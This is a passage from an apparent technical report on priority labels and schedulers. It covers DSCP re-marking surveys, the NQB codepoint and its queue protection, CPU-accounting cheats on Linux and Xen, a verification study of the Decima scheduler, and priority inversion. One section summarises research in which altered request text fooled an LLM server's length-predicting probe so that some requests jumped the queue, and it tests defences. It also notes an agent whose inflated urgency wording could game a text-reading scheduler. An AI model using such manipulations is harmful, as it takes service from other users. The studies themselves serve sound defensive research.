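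*Exploring DSCP modification pathologies in the internet* (Custura, Secchi and Fairhurst, 2018) is a larger study that added tests from commercial data centres. It covered more than 25,000 pairs of sender and destination, including the 9,202 mobile pairs from the year before, so the two studies are not independent. Over 70% of the sampled paths changed a marking somewhere. About a quarter of the 3,040 routers tested with IPv4, the older version of the internet protocol, altered codepoints, and one such router on a path is enough to change a packet's marking. With IPv6, the newer version, around 90% of routers left codepoints unchanged.

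In the same study, the choice of codepoint almost never stopped a connection from opening in some 12 million attempts, so marking a packet is safe, even if it often has no effect. Neither of these two studies measured whether routers gave marked packets better service, because the method involves reading only the label.

*Considerations for Assigning a New Recommended Differentiated Services Code Point (DSCP)* (Custura, Fairhurst and Secchi, 2023) lists seven kinds of re-marking that researchers have observed on internet paths. The table shows what each does to codepoint 46 (101110 in binary), which is used for voice.

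| What the router does | What 46 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sets all six bits to zero | 0 |
| Sets the first three bits to zero | 6 |
| Sets the first three bits to zero, except in values from 48 to 63 | 6 |
| Replaces the first three bits with another non-zero pattern | 14, if the new pattern is 001 |
| Sets the last three bits to zero | 40 |
| Sets the last three bits to zero, except in values from 48 to 63 | 40 |
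| Replaces the whole codepoint with a particular non-zero value | 18, for example |

The exceptions protect the range containing the codepoints for traffic that keeps the network itself running. Clearing only the first three bits is typical of routers that still follow the rules from before 1998. This was the most common specific fault in the 2018 study, affecting 11% of IPv4 routers in one round of tests and 7% in another. An outside observer usually cannot tell whether a policy, a mistake or old equipment changed a codepoint.

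### When re-marking reverses the order

When a network changes some packet markings and leaves others, a packet sent with high priority can end up behind ordinary traffic. Custura and colleagues call this priority inversion. It doesn't happen when a network erases every marking, because all packets then have the same priority. Engineers also use the term for a different fault in processors, which can occur even when every label is correct.

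The mobile survey found two cases. A Spanish operator changed nearly every codepoint to 18, which stands for a better class than ordinary service, but changed 18 to 0. Packets marked as low priority therefore ended up with a better label than packets that had arrived with 18. An Italian operator did the same with codepoint 10. Each operator may have reserved the value for its own use and cleared it whenever an outsider sent it, but the survey had no access to the operators' configurations.

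The IETF nearly adopted a codepoint that would have created a second route to inversion. It wanted to mark traffic that should give way to everything else, and one proposal was 2, or 000010 in binary. Routers that clear the first three bits turn 10, 18, 26 and 34, which all mark better-than-ordinary classes, into 2. Any later network that honoured the new codepoint would have put those packets behind ordinary ones. The IETF chose 1 instead. At the time, clearing the first three bits of a standard codepoint never produced 1, and Custura and colleagues advise the IETF to consider this danger before assigning any codepoint that would become 1.

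No sender in these examples made a false claim. The networks caused the damage, so authenticating the senders would not have prevented it. An operator that corrects only some labels has to check how each label then ranks against the others. Resetting every label to 0 avoids this problem, but it also raises the priority of traffic that senders marked as low priority.

### Policies against abuse, without counts of abuse

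In May 2005, Kevin Oberman wrote on a network operators' mailing list that ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network, had long protected its expedited service from unauthorised use. ESnet cleared the relevant bits at its border on all traffic not authorised for that service.

Hall (2005) quoted the message but disagreed with erasing the markings. Hall argued that an operator owes nothing to customers who have not paid for expedited service, but should ignore their markings and leave them in place. A customer may need the markings on its own network at the far end. Leaving them in place is better for customers, but the next network may then give the packets priority that the customer has not paid for.

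Oberman's message is evidence of a policy and the worry behind it, but it reports no attempts to steal service. Researchers have likewise measured re-marking well but not deliberate abuse. The surveys used test packets that the researchers had marked themselves, so they show what networks do to labels but not how honestly other people fill them in.

Counting false claims would require real traffic and a record of what each sender was entitled to. An odd codepoint is weak evidence by itself. SSH, a common program for logging in to remote computers, for example, used to send packets with codepoint 4 because it followed the rules from before 1998. Low rates of abuse on today's internet would not be very reassuring, because labels are lost in transit so often that they are hardly worth faking. Senders have more reason to fake labels on a platform that honours them.

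### Labels from Wi-Fi devices and web browsers

Wi-Fi equipment sorts packets into four access categories (voice, video, best effort and background), and packets in the higher categories tend to get the radio channel sooner. Most equipment chooses the category from the first three bits of the codepoint, so a sender's own label can affect how soon its packets are sent. Voice traffic is marked 46, whose first three bits are 101, or 5, so this equipment puts it in the video category. Some access points then multiply the 5 by eight to create a new codepoint, which accounts for the 40 in the table above.

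RFC 8325, which the IETF published in 2018, recommends a mapping that follows the intended meanings more closely. According to Custura and colleagues, the mapping depends on a packet's direction. Packets going from the wired network to a wireless device can keep top priority if they carry network-control codepoints. Packets with the same codepoints coming from a device get ordinary priority, as do packets with unassigned codepoints. An ordinary phone has no reason to send routing messages, so ignoring its network-control codepoints does little harm.

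*A Non-Queue-Building Per-Hop Behavior (NQB PHB) for Differentiated Services* (White, Fossati and Geib, 2026) notes that applications on Wi-Fi devices can still choose any category, including voice and video, regardless of what they send, and that nobody polices the choice. An operator can set a ceiling on the codepoints an access point will honour, but below that ceiling a file download marked as video competes on equal terms with real video.

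RFC 9218, by Kazuho Oku and Lucas Pardue (2022), lets a browser label each web request with an urgency from 0, the most urgent, to 7, which is for background work such as software updates. The default is 3. The server treats the number as a suggestion and can combine it with other information about the content, for instance that a page needs its style sheet before its pictures.

The scheme mostly avoids harm from false claims by limiting what a claim can affect. On a single connection, a browser that marks everything 0 only loses the ability to order its own downloads. Oku and Pardue advise servers not to use urgency to rank one connection against another unless they know both belong to the same client. One person's markings can still delay another's responses when a go-between, such as a content delivery network, merges many people's requests into one connection. In the worst case, all of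 one person's responses wait until the server has sent another's. Oku and Pardue suggest that a server that knows about the merging should divide its capacity among the responses instead of finishing them strictly in order of urgency. An agent gateway that combines several principals' calls would need a similar rule.

### A label with a cost attached

The non-queue-building (NQB) marking, codepoint 45, is meant to be safe for networks to accept from unknown senders. White and colleagues wrote the specification, which the IETF published in May 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its standards track. They argue that earlier priority classes were zero-sum and required operators to limit access or charge for it, and that such controls can be impossible to run across the internet.

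A sender may use NQB only for a small, steady flow, such as a voice call or the position updates in an online game. The flow should take no more than about 1% of a typical connection's capacity, which today means 500 kilobits a second. In any interval of T seconds, it may send at most RT bytes plus one full-size packet, where R is its maximum rate in bytes per second. This is a token bucket with room for one packet. At 500 kilobits a second, this limit allows a 1,500-byte packet every 24 milliseconds.

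A router that supports NQB keeps two queues. Ordinary traffic often has a deep buffer, which may hold 100 milliseconds' worth of packets or more because file downloads speed up until they fill it. NQB traffic gets a buffer of 10 milliseconds or less. The router serves the two queues with equal preference and reserves no capacity for either. A voice call benefits from the short queue because it no longer waits behind someone's download. A download moved into the short queue would go no faster, and it would soon overflow the buffer, so its packets would be lost or sent back to the ordinary queue.

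With a conventional priority label, the download would be served ahead of other traffic. A router can also test an NQB marking, unlike a Dynamo priority, by checking whether a flow marked 45 keeps to its rate.

White and colleagues accept that good incentives do not stop attackers or prevent mistakes. A download marked 45 by accident delays every call that shares the short queue. They therefore recommend, but do not require, that routers include a protection function to detect flows that break the rules and move or drop their packets. The function should judge a flow by how its packets arrive, not by its address or the application that sent it. They let manufacturers choose the algorithm.

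*The DOCSIS Queue Protection Algorithm to Preserve Low Latency* (Briscoe and White, 2026) describes an algorithm used in cable broadband that scores each flow for the queuing it causes. When a packet arrives, the algorithm multiplies its size by the current level of congestion, from 0 to 1, and adds the result to the flow's score. By default, the score falls by about 4 megabits a second. At a congestion level of 0.2, a flow of 10 megabits a second adds only 2 megabits a second, so it builds up no lasting score. At 0.8 it adds 8, which is faster than the score falls, so the score climbs. The algorithm lets a fast flow continue if it causes no queue.

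The algorithm acts only when delay in the short queue passes a threshold of a millisecond or two. It then moves arriving packets to the ordinary queue if their flow's score is high enough, and the required score falls as the delay grows. The move usually adds some delay and may put the flow's packets out of order. Briscoe and White intend this mild penalty. Without it, every sender could mark every packet 45 and leave the sorting to the router, which would use more memory and let the short queue fill more often.

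Briscoe and White also acknowledge weaknesses in the algorithm. It keeps scores by flow, usually identified by the two addresses, the two port numbers and the protocol, a choice they say has "no scientific basis". A program that splits its traffic into several flows gets a separate allowance for each, as a user with two accounts does under dominant resource fairness. An attacker with enough flows could also exhaust the router's memory for scores, causing the router to demote more innocent packets. The remedies they discuss are adding memory and moving persistent offenders' entire flows to the ordinary queue. Their document is informational and was published outside the IETF's consensus process.

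### The argument over charging

In *NQB claim of DSCP-*, a message to the IETF working group drafting the specification, Vasilenko (2024) of Huawei argued that no codepoint can work across the open internet until all providers agree to charge extra for it, and thought such an agreement impossible. Vasilenko expected people to abuse the label for gain if it gives access to unlimited capacity, and attackers to fill the capacity and shut out honest users if it is fixed.

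Vasilenko also dismissed monitoring every flow, one of the main defences, arguing that it takes too many resources on a large scale and that a router capable of it might as well give each flow its own queue and provide a better service. Separate scheduling for each subscriber would work, but only on the equipment that serves that subscriber directly.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether 45 is a priority label, and they agree on more than the tone of the message suggests. White and colleagues also think a real priority class needs limits or billing, and they too recommend separate limits for each user on shared equipment. On expense, they reply that the protection function can track a small number of troublesome flows, for example 32, and that separate queues for every flow are too complex for some links. They designed NQB mainly for home broadband connections, where few flows compete.

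When a router follows the specification and has queue protection, a cheat has little to gain and a provider has little to charge for. A router without protection is more exposed, as White and colleagues say, because one badly behaved flow can degrade the short queue for all the traffic in it. This supports Vasilenko's fear of attack more than the fear of profiteering.

The designers' case is weakest for older Wi-Fi equipment. These devices read the first three bits of 45 (101101 in binary) as 5 and put the traffic in the video category, which gets priority. The designers chose 45 partly for this reason, because it gives NQB traffic a separate queue on equipment that nobody will update. On the risk of abuse, they argue that such equipment already favours half of all codepoints, and that a cheat would do better with one of the other 31, which no protection function is likely to monitor. This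 is a good answer for traffic leaving a Wi-Fi device, but they concede that 45 creates a potential for abuse in traffic arriving from the internet.

They recommend that an operator delivering packets to a network that may not support the label either reset it from 45 to 0 or limit the traffic that carries it. If the operator polices the total, the suggested limit is 5% of the connection's capacity. On a 10-gigabit connection, that means a token bucket that fills at 500 megabits a second and holds about 6 megabytes. Excess packets continue as ordinary traffic. The limit is 5% because the receiving network may contain links with a tenth of the capacity, where the same traffic would take up half.

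Earlier in Vasilenko's thread, participants knew little about whether 45 would reach those networks. Jason Livingood of Comcast, an American cable company, wrote that every network Comcast connected with was erasing its markings, which made NQB hard to introduce. Sebastian Moeller, another participant, had tested an O2 home connection in Germany and found that O2 left 45 unchanged. Livingood suspected a configuration error. Moeller replied that designers should not rely on other networks' re-marking as a safeguard unless it is nearly universal, and asked for figures on individual home providers.

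The published specification requires routers that support NQB to keep statistics, such as counts of packets and drops, that let an operator detect mislabelled traffic. These statistics may eventually provide some evidence about abuse. An operator could not tell from the counts alone whether the mislabelling was deliberate or due to a badly configured program, but could trace the flows responsible and ask the senders.

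## Experiments on schedulers that infer what a job needs

Some schedulers estimate how urgent a job is or how long it will take from the program's past behavior or the contents of the request, instead of asking the user. Operating systems have allocated processor time this way for decades, and researchers now build schedulers for clusters and language models that make these estimates with neural networks. Several experiments have tested whether users can mislead these schedulers.

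### Billing processor time by sampling

A computer usually has more programs to run than processors, so the operating system switches between the programs many times a second. To share processor time fairly, it tracks how much each program has used and favours those that have used little. This also keeps a text editor responsive on a busy machine, because the editor uses almost no processor time while it waits for the next keystroke.

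In the 2000s, most operating systems estimated each program's processor time by sampling. A clock interrupted the processor at regular intervals, and the system attributed the whole interval to whichever program was running at that moment. A program that ran only between two interrupts was recorded as using no time, while one that had just started when the interrupt came was recorded as using the full interval. These errors canceled out over time, as long as programs did not schedule their work around the interrupts.

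*Secretly Monopolizing the CPU Without Superuser Privileges* (Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson, 2007) showed that an ordinary program could avoid running at the moments when the system sampled CPU use. Its recorded use stayed at zero however much it ran, so the scheduler kept giving it high priority. On a Linux 2.6 machine, the researchers ran it alongside an honest program that would use all the CPU time it was given. Each should have received about 50%, but the cheating program took 80%, the share the researchers had chosen for it. The monitoring tool listed the cheating program as asleep and using 0%, and it showed the honest program using 99.3% when it was getting 20%. An administrator would probably have blamed the honest program for the slowdown.

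The idea came from a dispute between doctoral students over who could use their department's computers before a deadline. The students did not use the method to settle the dispute, but they later tested it, with permission, on up to 32 of the department's machines. Tsafrir and colleagues had already seen the effect by accident, when the system counted only 2% of the processor time used by the program that drew a film on the screen, because the program's work happened to fall between interrupts.

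Of the seven combinations of operating system and scheduler examined, only Mac OS X was immune. It sets a timer for each event instead of running a regular clock, so it cannot measure CPU use by sampling at clock ticks. Its designers chose this for other reasons, such as saving power. The table shows the six vulnerable combinations.

| System | Where the scheduler got its figures | Extra favour for programs that seemed interactive |
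|---|---|---|
| Linux 2.4 | Samples | No |
| FreeBSD, older scheduler | Samples | No |
| Solaris | Samples, although the system also kept exact records | No |
| Linux 2.6 | Samples | Yes |
| FreeBSD, newer scheduler | Samples | Yes |
| Windows XP | Samples, although the system also kept exact records | Yes |

FreeBSD's designers knew that programs tend to synchronize with the system clock, so they used a separate clock to measure their CPU time. This prevented most accidental errors, but a program written to cheat could time its work around both clocks.

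The last column of the table refers to a newer feature. Films and games need a lot of processor time promptly, so a low tally of processor time no longer identifies the programs that people are watching or using. Linux 2.6 instead compared the time a program spent asleep with the time it spent running. If the program slept enough, the scheduler classed it as interactive and let it keep running after it had used up its allotment. But a program controls when it sleeps and when it runs, so it could set the values of both the samples and the sleeping pattern, even though neither was formally a self-declared field.

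### Why exact billing was not enough

Tsafrir and colleagues wrote a patch for Linux 2.6 that recorded the exact time whenever the processor switched from one program to another. The cheating program still got 80% of the processor time, because the scheduler overrode these accurate figures for any program it classed as interactive. When the researchers also removed this exemption, the two programs shared the processor equally.

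Another test points to the same cause. Linux 2.6 never classed programs at the lowest priority setting as interactive. When both programs ran at that setting, exact billing alone kept the cheating program from gaining an advantage. It got 46% of the CPU time, and the honest program got 54%.

The patch was a few dozen lines long. It made the routine that switches between programs about 5% slower but did not change the total work the machine completed. The routine that handles clock interrupts became 17% faster, probably because the cheating program ran less and set fewer timers. The greater drawback is that film players and games lose their special treatment. Tsafrir and colleagues argue that no pattern of processor use can identify such programs reliably, since other programs can have the same pattern. They suggest tracking how a program interacts with the devices that people use.

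### Rented virtual machines

Cloud providers divide a physical computer into virtual machines, which customers can use like separate computers. The software that does this, called a hypervisor, schedules virtual machines much as an operating system schedules programs. In *Scheduler Vulnerabilities and Coordinated Attacks in Cloud Computing* (2013), Zhou, Goel and colleagues found the sampling weakness in Xen, a hypervisor that Amazon used in modified form for its EC2 rental service. They compared the attack to a train passenger hiding whenever the conductor checks tickets.

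Xen gave each virtual machine credits at a steady rate, and at regular intervals it deducted some from whichever machine was running. A machine that woke up with credits left went ahead of the others so it could respond quickly to network traffic. Xen could not tell whether the machine had been waiting for traffic or had gone to sleep on purpose.

In the laboratory, a cheating virtual machine took up to 98% of one processor core. When it tried to take slightly more, sampling detected it and it got only 21%, less than its fair share of a third. In another test, six virtual machines shared two cores. The cheating one did useful work at 85% of the speed it would have had with a core to itself, although its fair share was 33%.

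For the EC2 tests, Amazon provided a separate computer so that no real customers would be affected. Amazon appeared to limit its small virtual machines to about 40% of a core. The cheating machine reached 85% when no others were competing for the core, more than double the share for the same hourly price. Other machines lost almost nothing when they were busy, because Amazon's version of the scheduler protected them. The loss therefore fell on Amazon, which fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. The researchers' tests confirmed that the fix worked.

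Zhou and colleagues also worked out a condition for resisting this kind of theft. If a machine sleeps for a time t when it could have run, its recorded use must not fall by more than t. Sampling at regular intervals breaks this condition because a short, well-timed sleep can keep a much longer run from being recorded. Exact billing meets the condition, and sampling at random moments meets it on average, because a machine that runs nine-tenths of the time will be running at about nine-tenths of the samples.

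Zhou and colleagues built one scheduler with exact billing and three with random sampling. All four held the cheating machine to roughly its fair share, slowed an ordinary benchmark by well under 1%, and made no significant difference to network delays. Two of the random versions still let the machine gain up to a tenth of a core's time because they sampled on a coarse grid. Zhou and colleagues preferred the third, which had no measurable overhead. Tsafrir and colleagues had been warier of random sampling because attackers have predicted the output of random-number generators before.

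In Xen, tracking each virtual machine's CPU use exactly was enough to stop the abuse, even though Zhou and colleagues left the preference for waking machines in place. Xen gave this preference only to machines with credits left, so with exact tracking, a machine that ran too much lost both its credits and the preference. Linux 2.6, by contrast, let programs keep the preference after their allotment had run out.

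Linux later adopted the Completely Fair Scheduler, described in *Controlled Preemption* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The scheduler adds up each program's actual running time, adjusted for priority, and normally runs the program with the lowest total. It also limits the credit a program can build up by sleeping. If a program wakes up with a total of 200 milliseconds when the lowest total among the others is 1,000, the scheduler on the machine Zhu and colleagues tested would raise the program's total to 988, leaving it 12 milliseconds ahead instead of 800. Zhu and colleagues found that the fairness rules of this scheduler and its successor still let one ordinary program interrupt another hundreds of times in quick succession, which can help it spy on the other. The Linux security team rated the threat as low priority.

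### A trained scheduler that can reward overstated work

Decima is a neural network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. Each job has several stages, some of which cannot start until others finish. For every stage, the network receives figures such as the number of tasks left and their average length. It then scores the stages that are ready, and the one with the highest score runs next. Networks of this kind have performed better than hand-written rules, but nobody can tell from the network how changing one figure will affect the order.

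Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, checked whether users could gain by misstating these figures. In each check, they took a moment when Decima would choose one user's job next. They then tested whether a second user could get their own job chosen instead by overstating the amount of work in it by any amount up to 20 times.

Testing examples could not rule out such an overstatement, so the software calculates limits on the scores for the whole range at once. If the limits show that the overstated job can never rank first, the software has proved that these lies do not work. Otherwise, it works backwards from the unwanted result to narrow the limits. If that fails, it runs a slower search that either completes the proof or finds a lie that works.

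In 298 checks, the software found 20 cases in which overstating the work moved the job to the front. The paper reports 257 cases in which the software proved this impossible and 28 in which it ran out of time, but the three counts add up to 305, not 298. Another 30 checks followed the scheduler through five decisions in a row and allowed overstatement by up to 10 times. Overstating the work helped the job in 8 of them.

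These rates would be lower in normal use, because Wu and colleagues picked moments when two jobs had similar scores. The results also do not show how much time a liar would save, or whether a user without a copy of the network could find a lie that works. They do show that claiming more work can help a job, even though a scheduler meant to finish jobs quickly might be expected to push that job back. The checks did not cover the more obvious lie of claiming less work.

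A simple rule such as first come, first served can avoid the problem, because a job's stated size has no effect on its place in the queue. Each of Wu and colleagues' proofs covers only one set of jobs at one moment, so an operator could not use them to promise users that honesty is always their best strategy. Wu and colleagues suggest adjusting Decima's training and building such checks into the training of future schedulers.

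### Predicting the length of a reply

Serving short jobs first reduces the average time until a job finishes. Suppose a 10-second job and a 1-second job arrive together. If the long job runs first, they finish after 10 and 11 seconds, an average of 10.5 seconds. If the short job runs first, they finish after 1 and 11 seconds, an average of 6 seconds. A language-model server cannot apply this rule directly, because the length of a reply is unknown until the model has written it.

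TRAIL, a research system, predicts the length of the reply instead. A small additional network, called a probe, reads the model's internal activity as it processes the request and estimates how likely the reply is to fall into each of ten length groups. The prediction is the average of the groups' lengths, weighted by those probabilities. If the probe gave a 70% chance to a group averaging 50 tokens and a 30% chance to one averaging 200, the prediction would be 95 tokens. TRAIL runs requests with shorter predicted replies first. Unlike Dynamo's hints, this doesn't require anyone to declare a length, but the user still writes the text that the probe's prediction is based on.

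Dai, Shahout and Sharif (2026), in *Jumping the Line*, altered the text of requests to reduce their predicted lengths. They tested four open models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, each with its own probe. On 200 instructions, the predicted lengths fell by an average of 73% to 83.4%, depending on the model. On 200 opening messages from conversations, they fell by 7% to 33%.

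The 83.4% fall was for Llama-3-8B, whose replies to the same requests shrank only from 455 tokens to 448. Reply quality, as judged by a language model, fell for all four models. The judge had preferred Llama-3-8B's replies to the dataset's own answers 84% of the time, and this dropped to 23%. A user who wanted a faster reply could have asked for a concise one, which cut the average length to 345 tokens and raised the preference rate to 90.5%.

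Unlike ordinary customers of a commercial service, the researchers had full access to the model and the probe, including their internal calculations. Keeping the probe secret would help but might not be enough, because requests altered to mislead Llama-3-8B's probe also lowered Mistral-7B's predictions by 59% on average, and those made for Mistral-7B lowered Llama-3-8B's by 25%.

A more accurate probe did not help either. The original probe for Llama-3-8B was trained on the dataset's answers, which were much shorter than the model's own, so it underestimated the length of replies by about 350 tokens even on unaltered requests. Dai and colleagues trained another on the lengths of the model's own replies. Its error averaged 49 tokens on new, unaltered requests. On altered requests, its average prediction still fell from 416 tokens to 48, while the replies averaged 346. A predictor's accuracy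 on honest requests is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform when users try to mislead it.

### How much the false predictions gained

Dai and colleagues then measured the effect on waiting times with Llama-3-8B running on one graphics processor. They used five workloads of 25 requests each, with 5 altered and 20 ordinary. When the server could work on 16 requests at a time, the altered requests finished 1.53 times as fast on average as their unaltered versions and moved up between four and five places in the finishing order.

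On average, the ordinary requests took about as long as before, but 43% of them finished later. At the 95th percentile of slowdown, requests took about 1.45 times as long. The share that finished later varied a lot, and was 37% and 55% in two other batches of the same test. When the server had room for all 25 requests at once, only 6% of the ordinary ones finished later.

Much of the 1.53-fold gain in these tests came from the altered requests receiving shorter replies, rather than from jumping the queue. A shorter reply finishes sooner wherever its request is in the queue. Another set of runs, also with room for 16 requests, helps to separate the two effects.

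| Test | How many times as fast the altered requests finished |
|---|---|
| Altered text and its false prediction | 1.43 |
| The same, with the server ignoring predictions and working in order of arrival | 1.22 |
| Original text with the false prediction | 1.10 |
| Altered text with the original prediction | 1.18 |
| Altered text and false prediction, with every reply fixed at 512 tokens | 1.05 |

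The false prediction alone seems to have produced a gain of 5% to 10%, although five small workloads give only a rough estimate. The test had 25 requests and room for 16, so no more than nine could be waiting at once. The gain could be larger on a busy public service, where the queue might be much longer.

The researchers tried two defences that change the prediction before the scheduler uses it. One rounds every prediction up to the next multiple of 32, 64 or 128 tokens. With multiples of 128, a false prediction of 15 tokens and an honest one of 105 both become 128, so the false one gives no advantage.

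| Width of the length groups | How many times as fast altered requests finished | How many times as long the worst-affected ordinary requests took | Ordinary requests that finished later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 1.42 | 1.43 | 55% |
| 32 tokens | 1.42 | 1.38 | 51% |
| 64 tokens | 1.35 | 1.21 | 40% |
| 128 tokens | 1.25 | 1.13 | 44% |

The gain with 128-token groups is close to the 1.22 that altered requests achieved when the server ignored predictions. This suggests that the widest groups removed most of the queue advantage and left mainly the effect of shorter replies. But wide groups also keep the scheduler from telling honest requests apart. The average prediction for unaltered instructions was about 105 tokens, so many would fall into the same group, and the server would lose much of the benefit of predicting lengths.

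The other defence raises all very low predictions to a minimum. A minimum of 120 tokens reduced the gain from 1.43 to 1.20 and shortened the worst delays, but the share of ordinary requests that finished later rose from 37% to 59%. Dai and colleagues also suggest training the probe on altered requests, or giving requests more priority the longer they wait, but tested neither.

### Urgency read from the text

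*Semantic Scheduling for LLM Inference* applies the same approach to urgency. A small language model reads each request and assigns it one of five levels, based on a scale that emergency departments use for patients. A more urgent request can interrupt one already in progress. Within a level, the server gives preference to requests likely to finish soon. When memory runs short, it clears the stored work of the least urgent requests first, so a false claim of urgency could make other users lose work already done for them as well as their place in the queue.

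When the levels were right, the most urgent requests in a simulation with bursts of up to 100 requests waited up to 8.7 times less than under first come, first served. As the small model's simulated error rate rose from 10% to 90%, the wait per token of reply rose from 0.02 to 0.07 seconds for the most urgent requests, and from 0.03 to 0.22 seconds for the next level. The average over all requests fell from 0.13 to 0.12 seconds, so an operator who watched only the average would have missed these longer waits, as with the false labels in the two-class queue in the section on queueing theory.

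The paper does not consider users who word their requests to look urgent. Its simulated mistakes are ordinary prediction errors, which move some requests up the queue and others down. Users who want faster service would all push their requests up, and the small model would receive more exaggerated requests as users learned what worked. The real test data came from about a thousand conversations with emergency hospital services, labelled by urgency, and cannot show how people would write if they knew their wording decided their place in the queue.

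An agent might cause the same problem without intending to cheat. If its developer tells it to stress the importance of every task so that the model takes more care, a scheduler that reads the text could treat all the agent's requests as emergencies.

### Measured and predicted values

Exact billing works for processor time because a program can lower its bill only by using less time. A prediction made from a request's text is not tied in this way to the resources the request uses, as the false predictions for Llama-3-8B showed.

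A scheduler can measure behaviour exactly and still be cheated if it rewards behaviour that users can easily produce. The cheating program in Linux 2.6 really was asleep as often as the scheduler recorded, and the useless loops described in the section on queueing theory really did keep machines busy. It is safer to measure use of the shared resource and lower a user's priority as that use rises, as the Completely Fair Scheduler does, because faking heavy use would then only hurt the user who does it.

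Measurement also comes too late to decide which new request goes first. Until a reply is under way, a server has to use a prediction, a declaration or the order of arrival. TRAIL can update its prediction as the model generates a reply, and Dai and colleagues tested how this affects false predictions. They followed 141 pairs of altered and unaltered requests whose replies both reached 256 tokens. At the start, the predictions for the altered requests were 95 tokens lower on average. After 256 tokens, the gap had shrunk to 20. Updating therefore corrects much of the error, but a request may already have moved ahead in the queue by then.

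An operator could also correct for a wrong prediction after the reply is finished. If a reply was predicted to take 15 tokens but took 448, the server could deduct the other 433 from the principal's allowance and place the principal's next requests further back in the queue. The same rule would work for lengths that clients declare. None of these studies tested it, but fair-share servers already keep the token counts for each user that it would require. The rule would not work for urgency, because the request and reply usually don't show whether the matter could have waited.

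## Priority inversion: how correct labels can still fail

Even when every priority in a system is correct, an urgent task can wait behind a trivial one. This happens when tasks share something that only one of them can safely use at a time, such as a file or a table of data. Programmers protect it with a *lock*, which a task takes before it touches the data and releases afterwards. Any other task that wants the lock has to wait, whatever its priority, because a task that broke in during an update might read half-changed data.

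### Three tasks and one lock

Suppose a single processor always runs the highest-priority task that is ready to run. A low-priority task holds a lock and needs to run for 2 more milliseconds before releasing it. A high-priority task starts, interrupts the low-priority task and tries to take the lock, but has to wait. At that moment, a middle-priority task becomes ready with 50 milliseconds of work that doesn't need the lock.

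The middle task outranks the low one, so the processor runs it first. The low task then finishes its 2 milliseconds and releases the lock, and the high task gets it after 52 milliseconds. If more middle tasks arrive in the meantime, the high task can wait indefinitely. This is *priority inversion*, in which a lower-priority task in effect holds up a high-priority one. It can happen even when every label is correct, unlike the inversion that networks cause by re-marking packets.

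The usual remedy is *priority inheritance*. While the high task waits for the lock, the low task runs at the high task's priority. The middle task can't interrupt the low task, so the high task waits only 2 milliseconds. The middle task starts later, but it was always supposed to run after the high task.

### Two protocols and their limits on waiting

Lampson and Redell described this three-task problem in *Experience with Processes and Monitors in Mesa* (1980). Mesa was a programming language that Xerox used for a personal computer's operating system. They proposed giving each lock the priority of the highest-priority task that ever uses it. A task then runs at that priority while it holds the lock. They regarded this as optional, because it adds overhead and the problem may be rare. They also noted that Mesa's tasks were cooperative, and that much of the design would not suit a system whose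 users compete.

Lampson and Redell described priority inversion before Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky (1990), who are often credited with discovering it in *Priority Inheritance Protocols*. Schneider (1998) pointed this out in a message to the RISKS online forum, but added that Lampson and Redell had not analysed their scheme for handling it quantitatively. Sha and colleagues did so for two protocols, assuming a single processor and tasks that never suspend themselves.

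Their first protocol is the inheritance rule in the example. It also works through chains, so if the low task is waiting for a fourth task's lock, the fourth task inherits the high priority too. The work a task does while holding a lock is called a critical section. Under this rule, a task waits for at most min(n, m) critical sections of lower-priority tasks, where n is the number of lower-priority tasks that could delay it and m is the number of locks through which they could do so. With three such tasks and four such locks, the limit is three critical sections.

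The limit holds because a lower-priority task can cause a delay only if it already holds a lock when the high-priority task starts. Once the lower-priority task releases that lock, it loses the inherited priority, and the high-priority task runs ahead of it until the high-priority task finishes. Each lower-priority task can therefore cause only one delay, and so can each lock, since two tasks can't hold it at once.

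Several delays in a row can still add up. Inheritance also doesn't prevent deadlock, where two tasks each hold a lock that the other needs and neither can continue. The second protocol, the *priority ceiling protocol*, deals with both problems. Each lock has a ceiling, the priority of the highest-priority task that may use it. A task may take a lock only if its priority is higher than the ceiling of every lock that other tasks hold. If the protocol refuses a task, the task blocking it inherits the refused task's priority.

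Suppose the high task uses locks A and B, and the low task has taken A. The middle task then requests B, which is free. The protocol denies the request because A's ceiling, which is the high task's priority, is above the middle task's priority. When the high task arrives, it has to wait for A but not for B.

Sha and colleagues proved that under this protocol a task waits for at most one critical section of a lower-priority task. If it had to wait for two, two lower-priority tasks would both have held relevant locks when it started. The second would have taken its lock while the first already held one, so the second task's priority must have been higher than the first lock's ceiling. But that ceiling is at least as high as the waiting task's own priority, so no lower-priority task could exceed it.

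This stronger guarantee requires the system to know in advance which tasks may use each lock, and it sometimes makes tasks wait for a lock that is free. The limit on delay rises if a task pauses, for instance to wait for data from a disk. A task that pauses n times can be delayed by up to n + 1 critical sections.

### What blocking adds to a deadline calculation

Engineers use these limits to check whether tasks that repeat at regular intervals will always finish on time. The standard formula for a task's longest response time R is

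R = C + B + Σ ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ Cⱼ.

C is the task's own running time, and B is the longest it can wait for lower-priority tasks. The sum covers every higher-priority task j, which runs for Cⱼ once in every period Tⱼ. The brackets mean rounding up, so the sum counts each time such a task can start before this one finishes. Because R is on both sides of the equation, engineers start with a guess and repeat the calculation until R stops changing.

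The table applies the formula to an example from Sha and colleagues, with times in milliseconds. Each task must finish before its next period begins.

| Task | Running time | Period | Longest blocking | Longest response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Middle | 40 | 150 | 30 | 150 |
| Low | 100 | 350 | 0 | 300 |

The middle task needs 40 milliseconds for itself, 30 for blocking and 40 for one run of the high task, a total of 110. But the high task starts again at 100 milliseconds and adds another 40, bringing the total to 150. The middle task meets its deadline, but one more millisecond of blocking would make it miss. Without blocking, it would finish within 80 milliseconds. The 30 milliseconds of blocking therefore delay it by 70 milliseconds, because it must also wait for a second run of the high task.

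### The Mars Pathfinder resets

NASA's Pathfinder spacecraft landed on Mars on 4 July 1997, and its computer began resetting itself during the mission. Reeves, who led the spacecraft's flight software team, describes the resets in *What really happened on Mars* (1997).

The computer exchanged data with its instruments in a cycle that repeated eight times a second. One high-priority task distributed the data from each cycle, and an even higher-priority task set up the next. The weather instrument's low-priority task took a lock inside a system function that lets tasks wait for messages, and several middle-priority tasks interrupted it before it could release the lock. The distribution task then needed the same lock to pass on new weather data, and had to wait. When the setup task detected that the distribution task had missed its deadline, it reset the computer, as designed. The reset postponed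 the rest of that day's activities until the next day.

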